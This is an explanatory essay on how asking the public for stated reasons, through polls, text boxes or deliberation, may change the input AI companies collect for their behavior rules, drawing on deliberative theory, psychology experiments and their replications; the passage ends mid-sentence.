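# Does Requiring Stated Reasons Change Public Input on AI Behavior Rules?

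## Ways of asking the public how AI should behave

Companies that build AI systems write down how those systems should behave, and some ask the public what the rules should be. Some surveys collect only votes or ratings. Other methods have people explain their views in writing, read strangers' arguments, or defend a position aloud in a small group. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied whether giving reasons changes what people think, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI. The question now matters to AI companies too, because how they ask may affect the answers they get.

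For example, should an AI assistant give its own view on a contested political issue, such as abortion or gun control, when a user asks for it? People can answer this without technical training, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. An assistant talks to so many people that even a slight lean in its answers could affect public opinion. But a user who asks a direct question and gets only a summary of different views may reasonably feel that the assistant is avoiding the question. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, used a request to debate politics as one of its examples when explaining why a model needs default instructions.

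### What behavior rules are

Behavior rules are written documents that say how an AI system should act. Two prominent examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target as well as a description. Staff train models toward it and test them against it, and they usually write it zero to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. The Spec contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which no user or developer can switch off, and a larger set of defaults, which hold until someone asks for something different. Objectivity is one of the firmer defaults. A user can override it only with an explicit instruction, not with a hint in the conversation.

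That arrangement survived the most recent revision, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29, 2026. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reported that users and developers may still ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. The revision groups the guidance under five values, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists as being faithful to human intent, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. Mowshowitz adds that few people would object to any of these values but that they often conflict. On the political question, for example, honesty seems to favor a straight answer to a user who asks for one, while concern for human agency seems to favor leaving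 users to make up their own minds. Asking people in a survey whether they approve of honesty and of agency would not help anyone choose between these two approaches.

Anthropic takes roughly the same position. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should by default "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do, but lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, change that default. OpenAI goes further and measures the expression of personal opinions as a form of political bias. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. When the models showed bias, expressing personal opinions was among its most common forms.

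Public input reaches the companies' rules for AI behavior through their employees. At OpenAI, staff collect comments from feedback forms, published criticism and organized efforts at democratic input, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The company changed some rules as a result, but conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In OpenAI's collective alignment survey, participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked responses by applying the Spec. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model. None of this gives the public a binding vote. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, considers it an open question whether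 outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

Public input is therefore evidence that an employee weighs, and its form limits how the employee can use it. A rating shows how much support a proposed rule has but gives little help with rewording it. Wording matters a good deal. OpenAI pointed out that a sentence telling the model to fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could be interpreted in many ways, each leading to a different ranking of the same responses.

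### Five ways to put the question

A company might ask the public to rate the statement "An AI assistant should give its own view on a contested political issue when a user asks for it" on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always).

The simplest way to get the rating is a plain poll, a survey that records choices, rankings or ratings without asking for reasons. Most published polls about AI are of this kind. Gold (2026) reported on one in *The public wants a say in AI development*, with 1,502 registered American voters, half of whom said that AI is moving too fast. A plain poll is cheap and quick, and each person's answer counts equally, apart from any statistical weighting. But it cannot distinguish between two people who both answer 2 for different reasons. One may fear that the assistant would sway elections, and the other may think that a machine has no views to give. A rule that let the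 assistant answer with a warning attached might satisfy the first person but would not address the second person's objection.

In a poll with a written reason after the answer, the respondent gives a rating, the software locks it, and a text box then appears for the reason. If nobody has announced the box in advance, writing the reason cannot have changed the rating, so the company gets explanations along with the same ratings a plain poll would produce. This holds only for the first question, because respondents then know they will have to explain themselves and may answer later questions with that in mind. It is also unclear how informative the explanations are, since someone who has already committed to a rating of 2 may simply write whatever makes it look sensible.

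A poll can also put the box for a written reason before the rating question. Writing first can change the rating, because respondents may notice a difficulty as they write, find they have little to say, or become more convinced. Asking one group for reasons before the rating and another group afterward gives a clean comparison, since both groups write about the same question and differ only in when they do it. If respondents cannot leave the box blank, either order is a reason requirement, a rule that people's views are accepted only if they state why they hold them. An optional box is a much weaker measure because respondents choose whether to fill it in.

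In the fourth format, respondents read other people's reasons before rating the statement but don't write their own. Someone has to select those reasons, and the selection may account for much of the format's effect on ratings. An organizer must decide how many arguments to show on each side, whether to correct false claims and misspellings, and whether to display how many people endorsed each argument. Respondents who see the endorsements learn which views are popular as well as why people hold them, and may follow the majority without weighing the arguments.

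In a live discussion, a few people talk in a room or on a video call, with or without a moderator, and give their ratings afterwards. They share reasons, as they could on paper, but they can also respond to each other. For example, a person who says that an assistant should never discuss its views may have to explain whether that includes its view of slavery. Because members of a group influence each other, ten groups of ten people provide less information than a hundred people answering separately, and an analysis that ignores this will overstate the certainty of its results.

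### What deliberation bundles together

Organizers of large public consultations rarely use discussion alone. In a deliberative poll, they survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot learns about an issue, discusses it over days or months, and agrees on recommendations. A small assembly is often called a citizens' jury. Both polls and assemblies are called "deliberation", which involves at least four things: receiving information, stating one's own reasons, hearing other people's reasons, and being watched while doing so.

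| Format | Information | Stating own reasons | Hearing others' reasons | Being watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poll | None | No | No | No |
| Written reason after the answer | None | Yes, too late to affect that answer | No | A little, if the writer expects a reader |
| Written reason before the answer | None | Yes | No | A little, if the writer expects a reader |
| Reading others' reasons | Whatever facts the reasons contain | No | Yes | No |
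| Live discussion | Whatever facts participants bring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberative poll or citizens' assembly | Briefings and experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns overlap more than they appear to in a table. For example, "Users can already tell the assistant to argue one side" is both a reason against changing the default and a fact that some listeners did not know. How closely people are watched also varies, since an anonymous text box exposes the writer very little, while a signed comment on a public website exposes the writer somewhat more.

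If a hundred people rate the political-opinions statement before and after a weekend of deliberation, and their average rises from 4 to 6, the rise could have causes other than the exchange of reasons. The briefing may have raised ratings by explaining that the assistant would speak up only on request. Some participants may have changed their minds on Friday evening while putting their own position into words, before they had heard anyone else's. Others may have kept their original opinion but changed their rating because the rest of the table seemed friendly and agreed with one another. A politician's remark about chatbots on Saturday may also have shifted opinion across the whole country by a point.

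A control group helps separate the event's effects from outside influences, such as a politician. Organizers survey similar people who don't attend at the same two times, so the event can't have caused any change in their answers. America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of about 500 American voters, had such a comparison. But a control group that receives nothing shows only the combined effect of the briefing, writing, listening and being with other participants. To separate those effects, researchers have to randomly assign people to conditions that differ in one component, such as a briefing alone and the same briefing followed by a text box.

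Researchers have mostly studied the four ingredients separately, because testing every combination would take sixteen conditions and even one full event is expensive to run. But the ingredients' separate effects do not simply add up. Stating a reason may have little effect on people who expect no one to read it and a large effect on people who expect to be challenged. If so, experiments in which people write alone would underestimate the effect in a group discussion.

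### What counts as a change

Whether stating reasons changes people's answers depends on which feature of the answers researchers measure. The most familiar measure is the shift in the average, which is the mean rating afterwards minus the mean rating before. Extremity is how far a person's answer lies from the midpoint of the scale, and a group's extremity is the mean of those distances. Polarization is how far apart a group's answers are. Researchers can measure it by the variance, which is the mean squared distance of the answers from their average, or by the gap between the average answers of opposing camps.

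Ten people can show why the distinction matters. Suppose they rate the political-opinions rule, discuss it, and rate it again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean distance from the midpoint (extremity) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Variance (polarization) | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Gap between those below and those above the midpoint | 2.7 | 5.2 |

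The ratings sum to 50 both before and after the discussion, so the average is unchanged, and an employee who saw only the average would conclude that the discussion had no effect. But the variance grew more than sixfold. Before the discussion, four of the ten people chose the midpoint and nobody was more than two points from it. Afterward, nobody chose the midpoint and six people were at least three points from it. A cautious compromise that the group could have accepted before the discussion would now displease most of them. The discussion may still have gone well. If the four people who began at 5 chose it because they had never thought about the matter, their later answers may be better guides to what they want.

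Extremity and polarization rise together in this example because the average is at the midpoint. In general, the mean squared distance from the midpoint equals the variance plus the squared distance between the average and the midpoint, so a group can become more extreme without its members disagreeing more. If ten people all move from 6 to 9, their mean distance from the midpoint goes from 1 to 4 and their variance stays at zero. Social psychologists call a shift further in the direction a group already leaned "group polarization", a confusing name because the members may end up in closer agreement than when they began.

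Group figures also don't show how each person's rating changed. If the ten people kept their order from lowest to highest, eight of them moved by two points and two by one. But the same two rows of ratings would appear if the person who began at 3 had ended at 9, a change of mind that matters a great deal to anyone asking whether arguments persuade. Telling these cases apart requires a study that links each person's first answer to their second.

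Two further outcomes require information beyond the ratings. One is knowledge, the share of factual questions that people answer correctly, such as whether a user can already instruct ChatGPT to argue for one side. Researchers measure it because a change of opinion is easier to defend when people have learned something relevant. The test covers only the facts its designers thought to include, and the people who write the briefing often write the test too.

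Equality of influence is how evenly the participants' views affect the result. In a discussion, researchers can look at who speaks and for how long, whose arguments other people take up, and whose initial position is closest to the group's final one. In a survey, influence can become unequal before anyone reads the responses. Suppose the three people who first answered 3, 4 and 4 dislike writing and leave a compulsory text box blank, and the company discards their answers as incomplete. The remaining seven answers average 5.6, so requiring reasons has raised the average by more than half a point without changing anyone's mind.

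## Why reasons might change the answer: the theories

When a company discards surveys with a blank text box, the average answer changes because the sample has changed. Most theories about reasons concern how having to explain their views affects the views of the people who stay in the sample. Political philosophers have mostly expected explanation to improve those views. Psychologists have been less hopeful, and some of their experiments suggest that people who explain a view become more attached to it without understanding it any better.

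### Public justification as a filter

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a decision is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it in a free discussion, where anyone may speak and people are swayed only by the better argument. Theorists who took up this idea call themselves deliberative democrats. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, finds that they agree on three requirements, though they disagree about much else. First, everyone has an equal vote, and a decision does not need unanimity. Second, before voting, people consider what would be best for the whole society and not just for their own circle. Third, they do this in open dialogue, where each person can get a hearing and nobody is afraid to speak. The third requirement rules out schemes in which people work out the common good privately and then vote, so a survey with a compulsory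 text box would not qualify, however thoughtful the answers.

The mechanism depends on having an audience. Suppose a campaign consultant wants AI assistants to give political opinions because the consultant expects those opinions to help one party. In a plain poll, the consultant can answer 10 without giving a reason. In a meeting, "it would help my side" persuades nobody on the other side, so the consultant has to offer a reason like "users deserve a straight answer". Having said that, the consultant can't easily object if the straight answers turn out to favor the other party.

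Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, describe a "civilizing and 'laundering' effect", an idea they take from the political theorists Jon Elster and Robert Goodin. People who must justify themselves in public more often offer arguments about the common good, but what they want may not change. Researchers can check this by comparing public statements with secret ratings collected afterward. If only the statements have changed, the company learns less about people's wishes than it would have from a poll.

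The theory therefore predicts fewer selfish claims, and a stronger effect in a live discussion than in an anonymous text box. It does not predict which way the average will move. Baccaro and colleagues considered whether discussing voting rights for foreigners in Geneva should lead people to favor extending those rights, since it is hard to justify excluding someone who is taking part in the discussion. They declined to predict this because some deliberative theorists think that what counts as a good reason depends on a community's own values. A shift in ratings also cannot establish legitimacy, because Habermas's claim is about whether the losing side has good reason to accept a result. A survey can measure only whether they accept it more readily after a discussion.

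### Polls and unconsidered views

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, criticizes ordinary polls for recording first impressions. He argues that most respondents have given the question little thought, and that one respondent among a thousand has little incentive to study it. Polls on AI behavior rules seem likely to have this problem, since many users have never noticed whether their assistant volunteers political opinions.

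Fishkin's remedy is the deliberative poll. According to Baccaro and colleagues, Fishkin calls the aim "systematic discussion", in which participants examine the briefing's arguments for and against a proposal. Moderators keep the conversation civil and stop anyone from dominating it, but otherwise leave it fairly unstructured.

If Fishkin is right, opinions should change most among people who had thought least about the issue or who learn most during the event. The new opinions should also last, which organizers could check by asking again a few months later. The theory does not require people to agree more afterward.

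A change of view is not necessarily an improvement. Baccaro and colleagues, like Fishkin, propose checking whether people's final views depend heavily on what the rest of their group thought at the start. If so, people have probably conformed rather than been persuaded. This check is useful but imperfect, because a group's initial opinions also determine which arguments its members raise. Even people moved only by arguments would therefore tend to end up closer to their group.

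### Reasoning as a way of arguing

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts at persuasion. The traditional view is that it evolved to help individuals think better. Listeners benefit from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they are wary of claims they can't accept on trust. A speaker can overcome this wariness by starting from something the listener already believes and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with that belief.

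If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be biased when they produce arguments and more objective when they assess someone else's. A speaker looks for support for their own view and stops once they have enough, because an opponent will supply the objections. In a group, this is an efficient division of labor. A person reasoning alone has the same bias but no opponent, and so tends to settle for superficial arguments.

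Their most striking evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in experiments where people worked in groups, 80% did. In the transcripts, most members changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. People also do better alone when they want the rule to be false. In one experiment, the rule was a stereotype about a group. More than half of the group members who tested a negative stereotype about their own group found the right cards, compared with under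 20% of everyone else.

But a person who has solved the card puzzle can prove the answer to the others, which nobody can do for the question of whether an assistant should share its political views. The result applies most directly to the factual parts of that question, such as whether users can already change the default.

If a company requires reasons, the theory predicts that people who write alone will mostly look for support for the answer they already favor. They will also drift toward answers that are easy to justify, which may not be the ones they would otherwise prefer. Someone who searches for an argument and finds none may retreat to a weaker position. In a discussion, the effect depends on whether the participants already agree. When like-minded people talk, each hears new support for the shared view and no criticism of it, so they come to hold it more strongly. People who disagree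 often move closer together when they talk. A reason requirement could therefore increase or reduce disagreement, depending on how the organizers choose the groups.

A 1979 experiment seems to count against the claim that people judge arguments fairly. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with nearly identical methods and opposite conclusions, and both groups rated the study that contradicted their view as much worse conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion and were producing counterarguments rather than evaluating the studies. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher can describe almost any unfair evaluation as the production of counterarguments. It also makes the theory less reassuring for a company, because many of the people it consults will already have opinions.

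In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but objects that people now also use it to reflect and make important decisions. If Evans is right, some respondents will think better after writing out their reasons alone. Mercier and Sperber (2019) later added that humans argue well but think badly about argument in the abstract, and so consistently underestimate how much exchanging arguments achieves. On this view, an organizer's hunch that discussion isn't worth the money is weak evidence, although the hunch may still be correct.

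### Thinking alone

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed that people's views can become more extreme just from thinking, even when nobody argues with them or agrees with them. How much someone likes a thing depends on what they believe about it, and as they think, they add beliefs that tend to fit their initial feeling. For example, someone who mildly dislikes the idea of an opinionated chatbot will think of more things to dislike about it.

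Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tested this with 64 students, who read descriptions of fictitious people and rated how much they liked each one from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers picked four people the student had rated moderately, at 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student spent 90 seconds per person either thinking about them or answering unrelated quiz questions, then rated the person again. After thought, 52% of ratings were more extreme in their original direction, compared with 39% after distraction.

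The whole difference came from descriptions with only four adjectives. With eight, thinking had virtually no effect. Tesser and Cowan had predicted this, reasoning that new beliefs are harder to add when they must fit many existing facts. But the students' lists of their thoughts were about the same after thinking as after distraction, so the experiment supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

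Tesser calls this effect polarization, though it is an increase in extremity. A group also becomes more polarized if its members begin on both sides of the midpoint. If five people at 3 and five at 7 each move one point outward, the average stays at 5 and the variance rises from 4 to 9. The theory makes no prediction about people who begin at the midpoint, because they have no direction in which to move. It predicts a larger effect on unfamiliar subjects, which for most people include the rules for AI systems.

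Writing down reasons might also make people's views more extreme. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) expected that merely expressing a view repeatedly would have this effect, partly because of Tesser's work. But thinking about something and analyzing one's reasons may be different activities. In a doctoral dissertation, *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, Min (2005) found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analyzing reasons made them slightly less so.

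What respondents have to write may also matter. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, distinguish reasons for a policy from a mechanistic explanation, a step-by-step account of how it would produce its effects. A reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling, and people who look for reasons may simply remember whatever supports their side. Explaining a mechanism is harder, and someone who has to explain how an assistant's opinions would change an election, step by step from a user's question to a vote, may discover that they don't know. Fernbach and colleagues therefore predicted that explanations would moderate people's positions more than reasons would.

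### Plausible but mistaken reasons

All of this assumes that people know why they hold their views. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that they often don't. In this account, when people explain a choice, they draw on general ideas about what would plausibly lead to such a choice instead of looking inward and observing the cause.

In one of their studies, 52 passersby at a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent, among other things. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers,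 here "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall the word pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

People also make the opposite mistake and cite influences that had no effect. Readers of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* reported that a description of a messy crib had made it more moving. Other readers found the passage just as moving without the description.

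Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also thought that people report the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. Wilson and Dunn's later review, *Self-Knowledge*, still holds that much of the mind, including attitudes, is inaccessible to consciousness.

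This suggests a test that a company could run. Suppose people oppose an opinionated assistant and write that it might sway elections. The company can show them a version of the rule that bars the assistant from discussing candidates or ballot measures. If their ratings don't change, the stated reason probably had little effect on them. It may still be a good reason, and an employee drafting the rule may care more about that than about whether it caused the ratings.

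The theory alone does not imply that giving reasons changes people's answers. People would also have to adjust their ratings to fit the reasons they came up with, which they might do without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinion and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Organizers who want to know whether a discussion changed people's views should therefore record those views beforehand rather than rely on people's memory.

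### Commitment in public

People who state a position in front of others may find it hard to abandon. Baccaro and colleagues suggest this is because speakers fear losing face if they change their minds, and because, having justified a position early on, they give extra weight to whatever supports it. Negotiators have a similar rule of thumb of discussing interests before anyone announces a demand. Opinions should therefore change less when a discussion opens with everyone's position, a prediction Baccaro and colleagues tested on students in Geneva.

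If public commitment does freeze opinions, it works against Habermas's filter, because the same audience that makes people find respectable reasons also makes them reluctant to give up a position when someone answers those reasons. But freezing may not be the right description. Baccaro and colleagues rely on a 1969 study by Jellison and Mills, which Mercier and Sperber cite as evidence that attitudes become more extreme when people are more motivated to think. A study with ratings from before and after could distinguish the two effects, because frozen opinions would not become more extreme.

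### The case for the plain poll

Political theorists such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young have objected that demands for reasoned argument favor people who are already articulate. A poll that doesn't ask for reasons gives every respondent the same influence, regardless of how well they argue or how much time they have.

Requiring reasons also raises the question of whether people should have to defend their values at all. Voters don't have to explain their votes. Someone who wants machines to stay out of politics may be unable to justify that view by anything more basic, but all justifications end somewhere, and a value doesn't deserve more respect because its holder can argue for it at greater length. Even selfish answers can be informative. "I don't want my phone to lecture me" doesn't appeal to the common good, and a filter of the kind Habermas had in mind might remove it, but a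 company that makes an assistant would want to know that users feel this way.

Privacy has a further advantage on factual questions. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century that a majority can be much more reliable than its members if they judge independently. If each of 101 people has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 people it is right more than 99.9% of the time. People who have talked to one another no longer judge independently, and one confident speaker can lead many of them into the same error. Pettit reads Rousseau's warnings about faction as a worry of this sort. On his reading, Rousseau did not object to debate, but feared that some citizens would be so impressed or intimidated by others that they would vote by the others' judgment instead of their own.

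The case is strongest when the question is clear and people already know what they want. It is weaker when the company has written a bad question, because respondents who can only choose a number can't point that out. A company can easily test the main prediction by making a text box compulsory for a randomly chosen group of respondents. Fewer of them should finish than in the group without one, and those who finish should be less representative.

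### When the result changes and nobody's mind does

Reasons can change a group's decision even if everyone is certain of their views and no one is persuaded. Suppose an assistant must refuse a request if and only if the possible harm is serious and the answer would add to what is freely available. Three people consider a request for details about a poison.

| | Is the harm serious? | Does the answer add to what is freely available? | Should the assistant refuse? |
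|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

On the final question, a majority votes for the assistant to answer. But a majority also agrees that the harm is serious, and a different majority agrees that the answer would add something. Under the rule, those two findings require a refusal. All three people have reasoned correctly, but only A belongs to both of those majorities.

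Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) generalized it in *Aggregating sets of judgments* under the name "discursive dilemma". In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by 2 to 1, although all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise.

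The problem also arises with less contrived numbers. If 60% of a large group accept each of two conditions, and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the other, only 36% accept both. A conclusion that requires both conditions would therefore lose by 64% to 36%, even though a clear majority accepts each condition.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining individual views can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every person equal weight and settles every question by the same method. A group can avoid inconsistency by requiring a very large majority on each question, but then it will leave many questions undecided.

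When the vote on refusal conflicts with the votes on its conditions, Pettit favors consistency at the level of the group, where feasible, even though the group may then adopt a decision that most of its members reject. If the conditions are matters of fact, one argument for following the votes on them is accuracy. Suppose both conditions are true, and each person has an independent 65% chance of recognizing each. Only about 42% of people will recognize both, so a large group that votes directly on refusal will almost certainly get it wrong. If it votes on each condition separately, it will almost certainly get both right. This argument doesn't help much with a condition like "serious", which is partly a judgment of value. Following the votes on conditions also gives whoever chooses the conditions considerable power over the result.

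Deciding by majority vote on each condition doesn't always make an assistant more cautious. If the rule were to refuse when either of two conditions held, one person might think only the first held, another only the second, and a third neither. Each condition would then lose 2 to 1, so the assistant wouldn't refuse, even though two of the three people favored refusal.

A company can run into this without holding a discussion. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on principles, which are closer to conditions than to decisions about particular responses. A company that asks people to judge responses directly could get a different rule from the same people. The same could happen if employees read a thousand written reasons and build a rule from the most common ones.

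The table compares what each theory predicts when a company asks for reasons instead of running a plain poll.

| Theory | Average view | Polarization | Equality of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public justification (Habermas) | Moves away from positions with only selfish support | Could rise or fall | Arguments count for more and status for less, if everyone can speak freely |
| Considered opinion (Fishkin) | Moves, mainly among people who learn most | Could rise or fall | Stays high with a random sample and good moderators |
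| Reasoning as argument (Mercier and Sperber) | Drifts toward easily defended answers when people write alone; follows the better arguments when opponents talk | Falls when opponents talk; like-minded groups become more extreme | People with better arguments gain influence |
| Thought alone (Tesser) | Moves further toward the side that most people began on | Rises if people began on both sides | No prediction |
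| Plausible reasons (Nisbett and Wilson) | Changes only if people adjust their ratings to fit their reasons | No prediction | People who explain themselves well may get undue weight |
| Public commitment | Changes little | Changes little | No prediction |
| Case for the plain poll | Shifts if the people who drop out held different views | Depends on who drops out | Falls |
| Discursive dilemma (List and Pettit) | Individual views stay the same, but the group's decision can reverse | No change | Votes stay equal, but whoever chooses the questions gains power |

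## Experiments in which people write reasons alone

Fernbach and colleagues tested their prediction about reasons and mechanistic explanations in three online experiments. Other researchers later repeated them with many more people and mostly did not get the same result. The experiments are still a good place to start because two of them randomly assigned some people to list reasons for their views, which is roughly what respondents have to do when a text box is compulsory.

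### Listing reasons and explaining mechanisms

In the first experiment, everyone gave mechanistic explanations, meaning they described step by step how a policy would work. The researchers recruited 198 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked about six policies, including a national flat tax, sanctions on Iran and merit pay for teachers. Participants rated their understanding of each policy on a 7-point scale, explained two of them, and rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45. People had apparently thought they understood the policies better than they did, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

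Eighty-seven of the 198 people had also rated their support for the policies at the start, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favor). Extremity, which can range from 0 to 3 on this scale, averaged 1.41 before the explanations and 1.28 after them. That drop is equivalent to about one answer in eight moving one point toward the middle. Extremity hardly changed for two of the six policies, merit pay and a higher retirement age.

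People who have just written a poor explanation may feel obliged to tone down their earlier answer. The other 111 participants therefore rated their support only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to tone down. Their average extremity was 1.19, lower than the first group's 1.41 before explaining. Some may still have felt silly choosing "strongly in favor" right after a muddled explanation.

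Fernbach and colleagues think that explaining a policy makes people uncertain about it, which leads them to give more moderate answers. In their data, people whose sense of understanding fell further were less certain of their positions, and less certain people were much less extreme. But the researchers did not randomly assign who became uncertain, so it may just be that people with moderate views tend to be less sure of them.

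The second experiment compared explanations with reasons. The researchers recruited 141 people and kept the 112 who passed an attention check. Each person wrote about two policies: 47 gave mechanistic explanations of them, and 65 listed reasons for their positions on them. Everyone rated their understanding and support before and after writing. The extremity of people's positions fell among those who explained and did not change among those who listed reasons. People's sense of understanding fell in both groups, but it fell less among those who listed reasons, and the drop in that group came from people who could not think of any reason.

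The evidence that explanations moderated people more than reasons did was weak. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two tasks had the same effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Fernbach and colleagues reported that theirs was below 0.05, but the test statistic they gave, an F of 3.90 with 112 people, corresponds to about 0.051. More importantly, even if the true difference were exactly as large as the one they observed, a second experiment of the same size would have had only about an even chance of reaching the threshold.

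Listing reasons left extremity unchanged on average, but with only 65 people, a small change could have gone unnoticed, and the average combined people who responded differently. When the researchers sorted the reasons by type, people who had given an evaluation of the policy had become more extreme, while people who had given other kinds of reason had not. In a survey about AI, "it's just wrong for a machine to have opinions" would be an evaluation, while "users can already tell it to argue one side" would be another kind of reason. But participants chose what to write, so people whose views were already hardening may have been more likely to write evaluations.

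In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy (cap and trade or a flat tax) or listed reasons for their view of it, and then decided what to do with a 20-cent bonus, a fifth of their pay. They could give it to a group campaigning for the policy or to one campaigning against it, keep it, or turn it down. Among people who listed reasons, those with stronger initial views were more likely to donate. This tendency was weaker among people who explained the policy, and among people with the strongest views, those who had listed reasons donated more often than those who had explained. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explanations reduce donations. But everyone in this experiment wrote something, so the gap could also have arisen because listing reasons made committed people more willing to donate.

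### Attempts to repeat the result

Eight years later, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) reported three repeats in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They preregistered all three, meaning they published their analysis plans before collecting the data. Two repeated the comparison of explanations with reasons, with 306 and 405 people, and one repeated the donation experiment with 343. Neither of the two larger comparisons detected the original difference, though each had a better than 90% chance of doing so if it was real and as large as it first appeared. As before, explaining a policy lowered people's sense of understanding, but it did not make their positions more moderate or reduce their favoritism toward their own party.

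Crawford and Ruscio also found that people who justified their existing beliefs came to hold them more strongly. For a company considering a text box, this is probably more important than the failure of the explanation effect, because most text boxes ask for reasons. Tesser's theory of thought also predicts this strengthening. Fernbach and colleagues had seen no such change overall, but their reasons group was much smaller.

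Yılmaz's master's thesis, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (2021), repeated the experiment twice more. Yılmaz used a pilot study to sort policies into moral and non-moral ones. Then 241 people in one study and 250 in another either explained policies or gave reasons for their positions. Yılmaz expected explanations to moderate views on the non-moral policies more than reasons would, but they did not. Explanations also did not lower people's sense of understanding more than reasons did.

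The largest test, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), found instead that people took more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy. It consisted of three replications and extensions with 5,139 people in Hong Kong. The policies were more controversial than the original ones, and the city had recently been through a serious political conflict. People there may have already learned explanations of how a policy would work from their own political side, so writing one out would be much like rehearsing an argument. This is a guess, but it would explain why a task that slightly moderated Americans' views on a flat tax in 2013 had the reverse effect in Hong Kong.

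The drop in people's sense of understanding has held up much better than the moderation that was supposed to follow from it. This may be because the drop has little to do with the policy being explained. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing seems to make people feel more ignorant in general. Someone who tried to explain how a chatbot's opinions might affect an election could feel more ignorant and still see no reason to change their mind about whether the chatbot should give its opinions.

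If this is right, a company that asked people for mechanistic explanations would get much the same ratings, but the people would feel less well informed. They might then be more willing to read a briefing or listen to someone who disagreed with them. Asking for explanations first could therefore be useful, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether the type of policy matters

*Too humble for words* (Levy, 2023) describes an explanation for the failed replications that Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, published with Marc-Lluís Vives in 2022. In their account, people support some policies for the results they expect. They support others because of a protected value, one they refuse to trade off against anything else, or because support marks them as a member of their party. Discovering that they can't explain how a policy works should matter only to people who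 care about how it works.

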